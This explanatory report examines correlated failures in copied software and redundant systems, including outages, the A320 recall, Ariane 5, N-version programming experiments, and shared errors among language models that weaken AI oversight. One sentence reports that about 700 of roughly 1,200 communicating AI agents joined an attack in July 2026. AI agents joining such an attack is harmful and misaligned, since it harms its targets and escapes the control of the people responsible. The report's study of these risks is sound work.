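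The main disruption ended at 2:20 pm, 14 hours and 32 minutes after it began. Repairing DynamoDB's addresses took 2 hours and 37 minutes, or 18% of that time. Virtual computers already running kept working, which limited the damage, but many customers and other AWS services needed to start new ones.

### Where the time goes

The time needed to stop a failure is the time people take to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act. Incident reports rarely record when understanding ended and deciding began, so the table combines those two steps. The table also includes the Google Cloud outage of June 2025.

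| Incident | Noticing | Understanding and deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Around the market open | Most of the 45 minutes | Not recorded |
| AWS, missing addresses | Almost immediate | 50 minutes to find the cause | 107 minutes |
| AWS, expired leases | Not recorded | Up to 109 minutes | 74 minutes |
| AWS, health checks | 82 minutes | 164 minutes | Not recorded |
| Google Cloud | 2 minutes | About 8 minutes | About 30 minutes |

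At Google, acting took longest, because engineers had to activate the off switch everywhere. The same was true in the first part of the AWS outage, though engineers may have spent some of those 107 minutes choosing a repair. In the British air traffic failure of 2023, understanding the problem took up most of the time until the manufacturer's engineers joined in.

At Knight, senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, and the company then spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find the source of the orders. Disconnecting the router would have ended the losses whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure telling its technicians when to do so. Disconnecting it would also have interrupted service to customers waiting for their orders, since SMARS handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares. But with losses of $10 million a minute, it was worth disconnecting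 first and investigating afterwards. On this reading, Knight's failure was in not deciding to disconnect the router while its technicians looked for the cause.

Knight had 89 minutes between the first e-mail, at 8:01, and the market open. The fault was already visible and the 212 orders had not yet caused any trades, so noticing the fault then would have prevented the whole loss.

Disconnecting first works less well for services that other systems depend on. AWS engineers could not leave EC2's management program switched off, because customers needed it to start new machines. In such cases, stopping the failure and restoring the service are almost the same task, and engineers need to understand a good deal before they can do either.

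### How well do people supervise fast automation?

Knight monitored risk mainly through a screen called PMON, which showed positions only after trades had taken place and sent no automatic alerts. It did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. During heavy trading, when staff most needed it, PMON fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. Even with perfect information, nobody could have reviewed the orders one at a time, because checking one of Knight's 4 million trades every second without a break would have taken 46 days.

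People also tend to fix what appears to have started the problem. According to Huang and colleagues, many engineers begin by reversing a recent change or fixing the bug that triggered the failure. This is often right, but in a metastable failure it leaves the self-sustaining effect in place. At Knight, reversing the change spread the fault to seven more servers. Operators who cut the load often can't tell how much to cut, as happened at Twitter.

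Human supervisors can also stop paying attention. The operator in the Tempe crash had only one car to watch but spent about a third of the drive looking down. A small staff can also get more calls for help than it can handle at once, as has happened to the remote workers who assist robotaxis.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from failures serious enough to investigate. When an operator notices a fault and stops it within a minute, there is usually no public report, so these cases can't show how often human supervision works. They do show that supervision can fail for several reasons, even in well-funded companies with skilled engineers.

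The usual answer is to have a machine, rather than a person, stop a fast process. People can choose a limit in advance, while they have time to think, and the machine can apply it within a fraction of a second. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's reading of the case, advises brokers to consider whether they have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Elsewhere in the firm, one of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit.

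The argument is strongest for plain repetition, because a simple count can detect it and stopping is usually safe. It also works well for retries, because a cap limits how far they can multiply the load from the first second, without anyone having to notice an overload. But as the formula shows, a cap makes a system safe only if normal demand is low enough.

The AWS outage shows that a fast automatic safeguard can also do harm. The safeguard that removed unhealthy machines acted on wrong information and kept removing capacity that customers needed until people intervened. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity that safeguard can remove when health checks fail. It also plans to limit new work in the system that fell behind with network settings, based on the length of its queue, and to regularly test how EC2's management program recovers. In every region, AWS switched off the automation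 that had deleted DynamoDB's addresses, until it could fix the timing fault and add further protections.

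## What changes when every copy has the same defect?

The AWS automation had failed in only one region, but the same defect could have caused problems in any of them. When many machines run copies of the same program, many can fail on the same day, and a failure in one is a sign that the others could fail the same way. Copying a program does not by itself make the average machine less reliable.

### The same average, a much worst day

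Suppose a company runs 10,000 machines, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. The average is one failure a day, whether the machines fail independently or all together. The difference is in the standard deviation, which measures how far the daily totals typically lie from the average. If N is the number of machines and p is the daily chance of failure, then:

Independent failures: √(N × p × (1 − p)) ≈ 1

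Fully shared failures: N × √(p × (1 − p)) ≈ 100

| | Independent | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | About 1 | About 100 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99.99% |
| Ten or more failures in a day | Once in about 25,000 years | Once in about 27 years, when all 10,000 fail |

The average number of failures is a poor guide to how many repair staff the company needs. If the staff can fix five machines a day and the machines fail independently, more than five will fail on about one day every four and a half years, and the staff will soon catch up. If all 10,000 machines fail at once, the same staff will need 2,000 days to fix them.

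Most real fleets fall between these extremes, but even a small shared risk matters. Suppose 99% of each machine's risk is independent and 1% comes from a cause that stops every machine. That cause would strike about once in 2,700 years, yet it would raise the standard deviation from 1 to about 10.

Shared failures also make a good safety record less informative. The fully shared fleet has a 69% chance of going ten years without a failure. On any given day, either every machine meets the shared cause or none does, so those ten years provide only 3,650 separate trials, even though the fleet completes 36.5 million machine-days. That is too few trials to rule out a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure each day.

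### Which triggers reach every machine at once?

Machines with the same defect fail together only if they also meet the condition that activates it at about the same time.

| Trigger | Which machines meet it |
|---|---|
| A date that the program handles wrongly | All of them at once, or time zone by time zone |
| A faulty update or data file | All that receive it, often within minutes |
| A storm or power cut | Those in the affected area |
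| An odd object on the road | One at a time, as each encounters it |
| A high-energy particle that changes a value in a computer's memory | One at a time, although a solar storm can raise the risk for many |

Several copies inside one vehicle can fail together because of a trigger that the rest of the fleet never encounters. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a China Airlines Airbus A330 that landed at Taipei in June 2020. Its three primary flight control computers failed at almost the same time at touchdown, which disabled the automatic brakes, the thrust reversers and the wing panels that help slow the aircraft. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

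Identical mechanical parts can protect against each other's failures, but as Ashmore and colleagues point out, identical programs with identical inputs cannot.

### A large fleet meets rare situations sooner

The A330 software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other reported failure of this type. One aircraft making four flights a day would need almost 6,000 years to match that. A maker can therefore test one aircraft for years without encountering a situation that the whole fleet will encounter fairly soon.

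Suppose a machine meets a dangerous situation once in 1,000 years on average, and every copy handles it wrongly. With N machines, the average wait for the first failure is 1,000 ÷ N years. After that, any other copy that meets the situation will fail in the same way until the maker corrects the defect, which takes 60 days in this example.

| Machines in use | Average wait for the first failure | Average number of further failures before correction |
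|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years | Almost none |
| 100 | 10 years | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | About 5 weeks | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | About 9 hours | 164 |

These machines fail one at a time, so the fleet has no single disastrous day. The harm comes from repetition.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. In July 2024, a faulty file from the company crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the defect got through the company's tests.

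The program on each computer compares activity there with patterns that may indicate an attack. CrowdStrike sends out new patterns in separate data files, so it can respond to new methods of attack without changing the program. In February 2024 it released a version of the program with a new type of pattern. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

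The mismatch caused no trouble for five months. Until July, the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. The 12 automated test cases contained the same wildcard. CrowdStrike had also successfully sent out several files of the new type, but none of them activated the defect.

On 19 July the company sent out a file with a specific pattern in the 21st field. A separate checking program approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. On customers' computers, the security program tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20, so it read memory beyond the end of the list. Part of the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

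The defective code had been on these computers for months, and the new file activated it on all of them within a short time. CrowdStrike tested each new version of the program extensively but did not release these data files in stages. As in Google's June 2025 outage, the company had released its code cautiously, but new data made the copies fail simultaneously.

CrowdStrike sent out a corrected file 78 minutes after the faulty one, but many computers could not receive it because they crashed each time they started. Staff had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and encrypted disks often required a separate recovery key. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been before. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was essentially complete.

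### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its software uses a learned model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot (an automated program). The model needs a list of the request characteristics, called features, that it uses to make this estimate. According to Cloudflare (2025), the company rebuilt the list every five minutes and quickly sent it to every machine in its network so the model could keep up with new attacks.

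At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions in a database. The query that built the software's list of features did not specify which part of the database to search, so after the change it returned duplicate entries. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60, but the new list exceeded the limit. The published figures don't fully explain this, because Cloudflare says the file containing the list doubled in size, which would mean only about 120 features.

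The limit was meant to keep the software from using too much memory. When a list exceeded it, the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The limit would have done little harm if the software had rejected the oversized list and kept the previous one.

Some customers were still on an older version, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero, marking it as a likely bot. Websites that blocked suspected bots would therefore have turned away many real visitors. Neither version handled the list correctly, so using differently built software did not by itself prevent the failure.

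Engineers at first suspected an attack. The whole network kept recovering and failing again, because only part of the database had the new permissions and each new list could be good or bad. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. The engineers were not confident that the list was the cause until 13:37, more than two hours after the errors began.

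Engineers stopped production of new lists at 14:24 and confirmed that an older one worked. By 14:30 they had sent it to the whole network, using the same system that had distributed the bad list just as quickly, and most traffic was flowing again. During recovery, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the customer dashboard. The last services returned to normal at 17:06.

### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

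On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly pitched down. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of US investigators' records.

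Elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, help move the control surfaces on an A320's tail and wings. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls depend on. It told airlines to replace ELAC software version L104 with the previous version, L103+. *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (The National, 2025) cites industry sources who put the number of affected aircraft at about 6,000, more than half of all A320-family jets.

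A high-energy particle of radiation can change a 0 stored in a computer to a 1, or the reverse, but software can make the damage harmless. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes an airliner's landing gear system that kept three copies of every critical value, so the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. Daniels guesses that L104 contained a new function without enough protection of this kind, and that the aircraft's other computers did not check its results.

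The cause had not been settled by July 2026. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), an order from the European aviation regulator, still called the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The French notice says the pitch-down probably happened as control passed from one ELAC to another and does not mention radiation.

Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus point to this difference. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, they allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring problem during such switchovers. No investigator has endorsed this claim. Both explanations could be right if a corrupted value caused the switchover, but that is also unproven.

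Regulators acted before anyone had established the cause. They reasoned, in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), that the same unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop on other aircraft of the same design. The JetBlue flight dived only briefly, but in the worst case an ELAC malfunction could move the elevators far enough to overstress the aircraft. Affected aircraft therefore needed the change before they could carry passengers again.

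The recall came 29 days after the incident. If the 6,000 aircraft averaged five flights a day, they made about 870,000 flights with the suspect software in that time. The regulators' orders cite only the JetBlue incident, so the chance of a similar upset on any one flight was probably very small. But so many aircraft used L104 that even a small chance justified the recall.

### Corrections are copied too

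The A320 recall also shows that copying can make a defect easier to correct. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported Airbus's statement that, within days, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed the change. The FAA estimated that about 550 of the aircraft were registered in the United States and that each would need three hours of work, at a labour cost of $255.

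A maker needs to diagnose a shared defect only once, whereas thousands of human operators may each have to learn from their own mistakes or be trained separately. In the earlier example of 10,000 machines, an uncorrected defect would cause about 100 failures in ten years. If the maker corrects every copy 60 days after the first failure, the average total falls to 2.6.

This advantage depends on how the trigger reaches the machines. If they encounter it one at a time, the first failure can reveal the defect in time to correct the others. But a date or a faulty file can reach all of them at once, and every copy may fail before anyone knows about the defect, in which case a correction can only shorten the failure.

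Failures are also easier to study when every copy behaves the same way. CrowdStrike used the memory record of one affected computer to illustrate the cause of millions of crashes. If every machine had run different software, investigators would have had to check whether each crash had the same cause. But studying one copy helps only if investigators can identify the trigger and reproduce it. The A320s had the same software, yet the cause of the dive was still unclear more than eight months later.

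Some machines cannot easily receive a correction. The computers that crashed in July 2024 could not stay on long enough to download one. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Spriggs (2025) wrote that, as he understood it, older A320s needed a replacement computer while newer ones could accept a download. EASA lists both loadable and non-loadable versions of the ELAC, which supports his explanation.

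A correction can also introduce a new error into every copy. L104 was itself a safety update, meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. Going back to L103+ presumably meant giving up that protection for a while. Distributing a correction faster reduces the failures caused by the old defect but leaves less time to discover a new one. Staged rollouts are one way to manage this tradeoff, which also arises when companies recall the software in driverless taxis.

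### Copied defects and contagion

Many machines can also fail together through contagion, in which a failure in one machine helps cause a failure in the next. The machines need not run the same program. With a purely copied defect, each machine would fail under the same condition even if it had no contact with the others.

| | Machines have little influence on one another | Machines influence one another |
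|---|---|---|
| Different programs | Scattered failures with separate causes | Trading programs in the 2010 Flash Crash |
| Copies of one program | Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software | Google's restarting servers in June 2025 |

Cloudflare's outage was mainly a copied failure. A central source sent the bad list to many machines, and a machine that crashed did not make others crash. Google's outage began in the same way but became partly contagious when the restarting servers slowed one another down.

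Similarity can turn a small contagion into a large one. Suppose each failing machine sends a harmful message to five others, and only machines with a certain defect fail when they receive it. If 10% of the machines have the defect, each failure causes 0.5 more on average, and the outbreak ends after a total of about two:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2

If every machine has the defect, one failure leads to 5, then 25, then 125, until few working machines remain. In this example, failures multiply only if more than 20% of machines have the defect, because at 20% each failure causes exactly one more.

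*Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes* (Feldman, Dant and Lutters, 2018) argues that mass behaviour depends on how similar machines are and how closely they are connected. In its imagined example, thousands of identical driverless cars flee a wildfire and follow the same route into the flames, because none can recognise a burning road. A different, poorly made car breaks down and blocks the road, so the routing system sends the others elsewhere. The example illustrates the argument but is not evidence that real fleets would behave this way.

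Both mechanisms may have been at work in July 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents that could exchange messages joined one attack, according to METR, a research group that tests AI systems.

After a failure, it can be hard to tell contagion from a shared defect, because machines that act alike may have spread the failure to one another or reacted separately to the same input. One test is to run copies in isolation and give each the same input. If they still fail, contagion is not needed to explain the failure, although it may have made the failure worse. The difference matters to operators because disconnecting machines can stop contagion, but it leaves a copied defect in place and may prevent the machines from receiving the fix.

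## Do backups and differently built versions protect against a shared defect?

A spare computer running the same program cannot protect against a defect in that program, because both copies fail the same way when given the same input. Engineers can instead have separate teams write different programs for the same task, hoping the teams will make different mistakes. This helps, but much less than its early supporters expected.

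### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its launch sequence began, broke up and exploded. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's angle and movement. One supplied data to the flight computer while the other ran as a backup, ready to take over at once. The two had the same hardware and software, nearly all of it from the earlier Ariane 4.

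The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. According to BTW Media, the software converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. A signed 16-bit number cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded this limit and the conversion failed.

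The rocket did not need this value in flight. It came from an alignment function, which works out which way is down and which is north while a rocket stands still on the pad. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had kept the function running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart the countdown without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but it stayed, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that had worked well.

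Engineers had found seven variables for which such conversions could fail, and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80% and because they believed that these values had physical limits or a wide safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against flight data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

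The specification also required the unit's processor to shut down after any error of this kind. That makes sense if a random hardware fault caused the error, because the other unit can take over. But the backup had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. In the Board's view, the rule had switched off two healthy units.

Identical backups have failed together in other cases. Ashmore and colleagues report that, years before the 2023 failure at NATS, a main server and its backup there also shut down together, which affected up to 230,000 passengers. They also mention a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft had enough momentum and mechanical control to keep flying while they restarted, and the pilot did not notice.

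A backup written by another team might have saved Ariane 5 by protecting the conversion or using a larger number format. But that team would have worked from the same specification, which included the shutdown rule and omitted Ariane 5's trajectory. The Inquiry Board recommended other remedies: switching off the alignment function at lift-off, never letting a sensor stop sending its best estimate, and testing the complete system with realistic flight data. It concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the problem.

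### Several versions and a vote

Using differently built versions for one task is called design diversity. In its best-known form, N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification. All of them run on the same input, and a simple program called a voter accepts the majority answer. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two fail together. If each fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, then:

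P(at least two of three fail) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 3 in a million, so voting would make the system more than 300 times as reliable as a single version.

Two versions are enough if the system can stop safely. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish railways used two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs' outputs differed. Neither response required anyone to identify the faulty program first.

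A recovery block runs one version of a program, checks the result, and goes back and tries another version if the result fails the check. In a trial on a naval command system of about 8,000 lines, cited by Ashmore and colleagues, this method dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%. It made the program larger and slower, and it only works on errors that the check can detect.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

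The 1-in-1,000 example above holds only if failures are independent. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified anti-missile system. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set of tests for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

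Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which other researchers had already tested on several million cases. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number would be about 126. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

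The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but can fail on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the reference point at the end or in the middle. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did.

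About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The researchers suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others, or that ordinary testing removes one programmer's slips more easily than misconceptions that several programmers share. Similar teaching at one university does not explain the pattern, because all the shared faults they had analysed affected programs from both universities.

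The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that N-version programming was useless, but they advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students called the experiment a small class project with inadequate testing and argued that a more careful process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), teams wrote six versions of a program, each in a different language. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

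Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed independently. Two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification told programmers so much about how to do the work that it left little room for the programs to differ. Knight and Leveson's own specification was short because they had deliberately left out such instructions.

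The reply compares failure rates in several experiments. In this table, a majority vote among three versions fails when at least two of them fail.

| Experiment | Versions written | Average failures per million, one version | Average failures per million, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Kelly at UCLA | 18 | 270,000 | 200,000 |

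The inputs in Kelly's experiment may have been chosen to be difficult, so its failure rates are not directly comparable with the others. In the other two experiments, voting reduced failures by factors of about 18 and 30. But if the failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been independent, a majority of three versions would have failed only about once in a million inputs, instead of 40 times.

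The NASA experiment is the strongest evidence in the reply. Its developers used a process closely related to UCLA's, Kelly took part, and the researchers also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. But nobody had compared development methods on the same problem, so it is still unclear whether a different method would reduce shared failures.

Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph, one of the critics, objected that a voter would accept a wrong answer only if the versions agreed on it. This objection has more force for a railway that can turn its signals red, where two different wrong answers would only stop the trains, than for an aircraft. An aircraft must keep flying, so having no usable answer is still a failure.

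### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

The students at the two universities had no contact with each other, yet their programs failed on the same inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this can happen without communication or copying if some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Suppose many programmers could write a program for some task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of their programs that would fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. The chance that two programs both fail then follows in four steps:

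1. A program chosen at random fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average difficulty.
2. On one particular input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the programmers worked independently.
3. Across all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of that square, E[θ²].
4. The variance, a measure of how much difficulty varies between inputs, is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging this gives:

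P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value we would get if the failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Isolating the teams therefore cannot make the failures independent. If the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail on it too.

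For example, suppose 0.1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.5 and the rest 0. A single version fails with probability 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. If versions failed independently, two would both fail with probability 0.0005², or 0.25 in a million. The true figure is 0.001 × 0.5², or 250 in a million, which is 1,000 times as high.

In the next table, a single version always fails 500 times in a million, but the difficulty is spread differently across the inputs.

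| Share of inputs that are hard | Difficulty of those inputs | Both of two fail, per million | At least two of three fail, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 50 | 140 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 250 | 500 |
| 0.0625% | 0.8 | 400 | 560 |

In the third row, voting among three versions is no better than using one. In the fourth it is worse, because most programmers get the hard inputs wrong and their versions outvote any correct ones. Adding more versions would not help in either case. These are extreme examples, and the experiments suggest that voting usually works better on real problems, but nobody can measure the difficulty of every input beforehand to find out which row applies.

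### Making the versions differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions came from the same pool of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, such as different languages or algorithms. An input may then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B:

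P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, says this is theoretically possible when developers force the versions to differ.

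Two versions that use different methods fail together as rarely as independence predicts only if very few inputs are hard for both. Suppose 0.1% of inputs are hard for each method, and each version fails on half of its hard inputs. If the two sets of hard inputs do not overlap, the versions never fail together. If a tenth of each set is hard for both methods, they fail together on 25 inputs in a million, 100 times the rate that independence predicts. To match independence, the overlap could be no more than one in a thousand of each method's hard inputs.

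There is some evidence that different methods produce different mistakes. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. Versions in different languages were more diverse, partly because programmers were more likely to write a certain kind of loop incorrectly in C than in Pascal. However, combining versions helped less as the individual versions became more reliable. This is discouraging for safety-critical systems, whose developers want each version to be very reliable to begin with.

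### Dissimilar flight computers

Aircraft makers have used design diversity for decades. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two kinds of computer for its elevators, the ELACs (which were involved in the 2025 recall) and the SECs. The two kinds came from different manufacturers and used different processors. Each computer has one channel that controls and another that checks it, each with its own program, so there are four different programs. If the two channels disagree for long enough, the computer disconnects and another takes over. Any one of the computers can control the aircraft.

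The Boeing 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each with three different processors. Boeing originally wanted separately written software as well, but on an earlier project the separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that the answers destroyed their independence. On the 777, most of the diversity comes from the processors and from the compilers, the programs that translate source code for each processor. This protects against a defect in one processor or compiler, but much less against a misunderstood requirement.

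The A320's dissimilar computers proved useful at least once in the 1.5 million hours the fleet had flown by December 1992. On one flight the air conditioning failed, and both elevator aileron computers (ELACs) stopped because they contained parts from a batch that could not tolerate the required range of temperatures. The spoiler elevator computers (SECs) took over. The incident is good evidence for using different hardware, but it did not test whether different software fails independently.

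It also takes a very long service record to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. The usual target for an airliner's flight controls is less than one such failure in a billion flight hours. If a fleet flies n hours without one, a common statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n per hour. For 1.5 million hours, that upper limit is 2 in a million, or 2,000 times the target. Showing that the fleet meets the target this way would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

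Later records give better figures, but only for software already in use. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite a tentative analysis of US aviation records. It covered systems whose failures had led regulators to issue safety orders, and estimated their failure rates at between one per million hours and one per 100 million hours. These rates are excellent by most standards, but they fall short of one failure per billion hours. They do not show how much of the reliability came from diversity and how much from careful development.

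Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately built programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. A test long enough to show how often two very reliable programs fail together would take about as long as a test of the whole system. Airbus built each program to the strictest software standard of the time and treated the differences between them as an extra precaution, rather than relying on a calculation that assumed independence.

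### Do different AI models make the same errors?

Cost used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may have more in common than programs written by 27 students. Using several models would help only if the models have difficulty with different things.

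*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

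*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Two very accurate models will often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers used a measure that adjusts for this.

The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Such agreement is a serious problem for a voting system, because two models with the same wrong answer will outvote a third that is right. It matters less where people use a second model only to raise an alarm, since any disagreement is then useful.

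Both studies dealt with language models, and driving models might behave differently. But in driving tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, the four best models all scored zero when a wall blocked the road, so a vote among them would not have stopped the car. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, this deliberately unusual scene was an input with a difficulty close to 1.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Shared errors also matter when many organisations use the same or very similar models to make separate decisions. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

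Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant who applies to all ten has about a one in 10 million chance of being rejected by every one. If they all use the same model and it scores each applicant the same way every time, the chance is one in five. As with fleets of identical machines, sharing a model doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but here the same applicants suffer all of them.

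Monoculture can also make decisions worse overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model of firms hiring from one pool of applicants to show that each firm can have good reason to adopt the more accurate algorithm, yet the firms can make worse choices as a group once they all use it. The paper does not measure whether this happens in real hiring. Similar models from different companies may cause a milder version of the same problem, and Kim and colleagues found effects of this kind in their hiring task.

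### Redundant driving systems

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models four designs for a car that drives itself on highways without human supervision. In one design, three channels each perform the whole driving task with different software. Two identical voters compare the channels' outputs and treat similar outputs as agreeing, because two correct programs may choose slightly different paths. If no two channels agree, the car follows a stopping manoeuvre prepared in advance.

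The researchers allowed for failures of one channel alone and common-cause failures that affect two or three at once. A failed channel can go silent or send unsafe commands. If two channels send matching unsafe commands, they outvote the third. The car is also in danger if two channels go silent and the third is wrong, because the voters then have nothing to compare it with.

A calculation shows why common causes of failure deserve so much attention. Suppose each of three channels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a trip, and 1% of that risk comes from a cause that disables all three.

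| How at least two channels fail | Chance per trip |
|---|---|
| Separately, by coincidence | About 0.03 in a million |
| Together, from the shared cause | 1 in a million |

The shared cause accounts for 97% of the danger, though only 1% of each channel's risk. Making each channel more reliable would hardly help unless it also reduced the shared risk.

Drago and colleagues assume in their model that failures occur at a constant average rate, which suits worn components better than software that fails whenever a certain scene appears. They also assume that common causes never affect simple parts such as the voters, because engineers can verify these completely. But the two voters are identical, so any defect that verification missed would be in both, as on Ariane 5.

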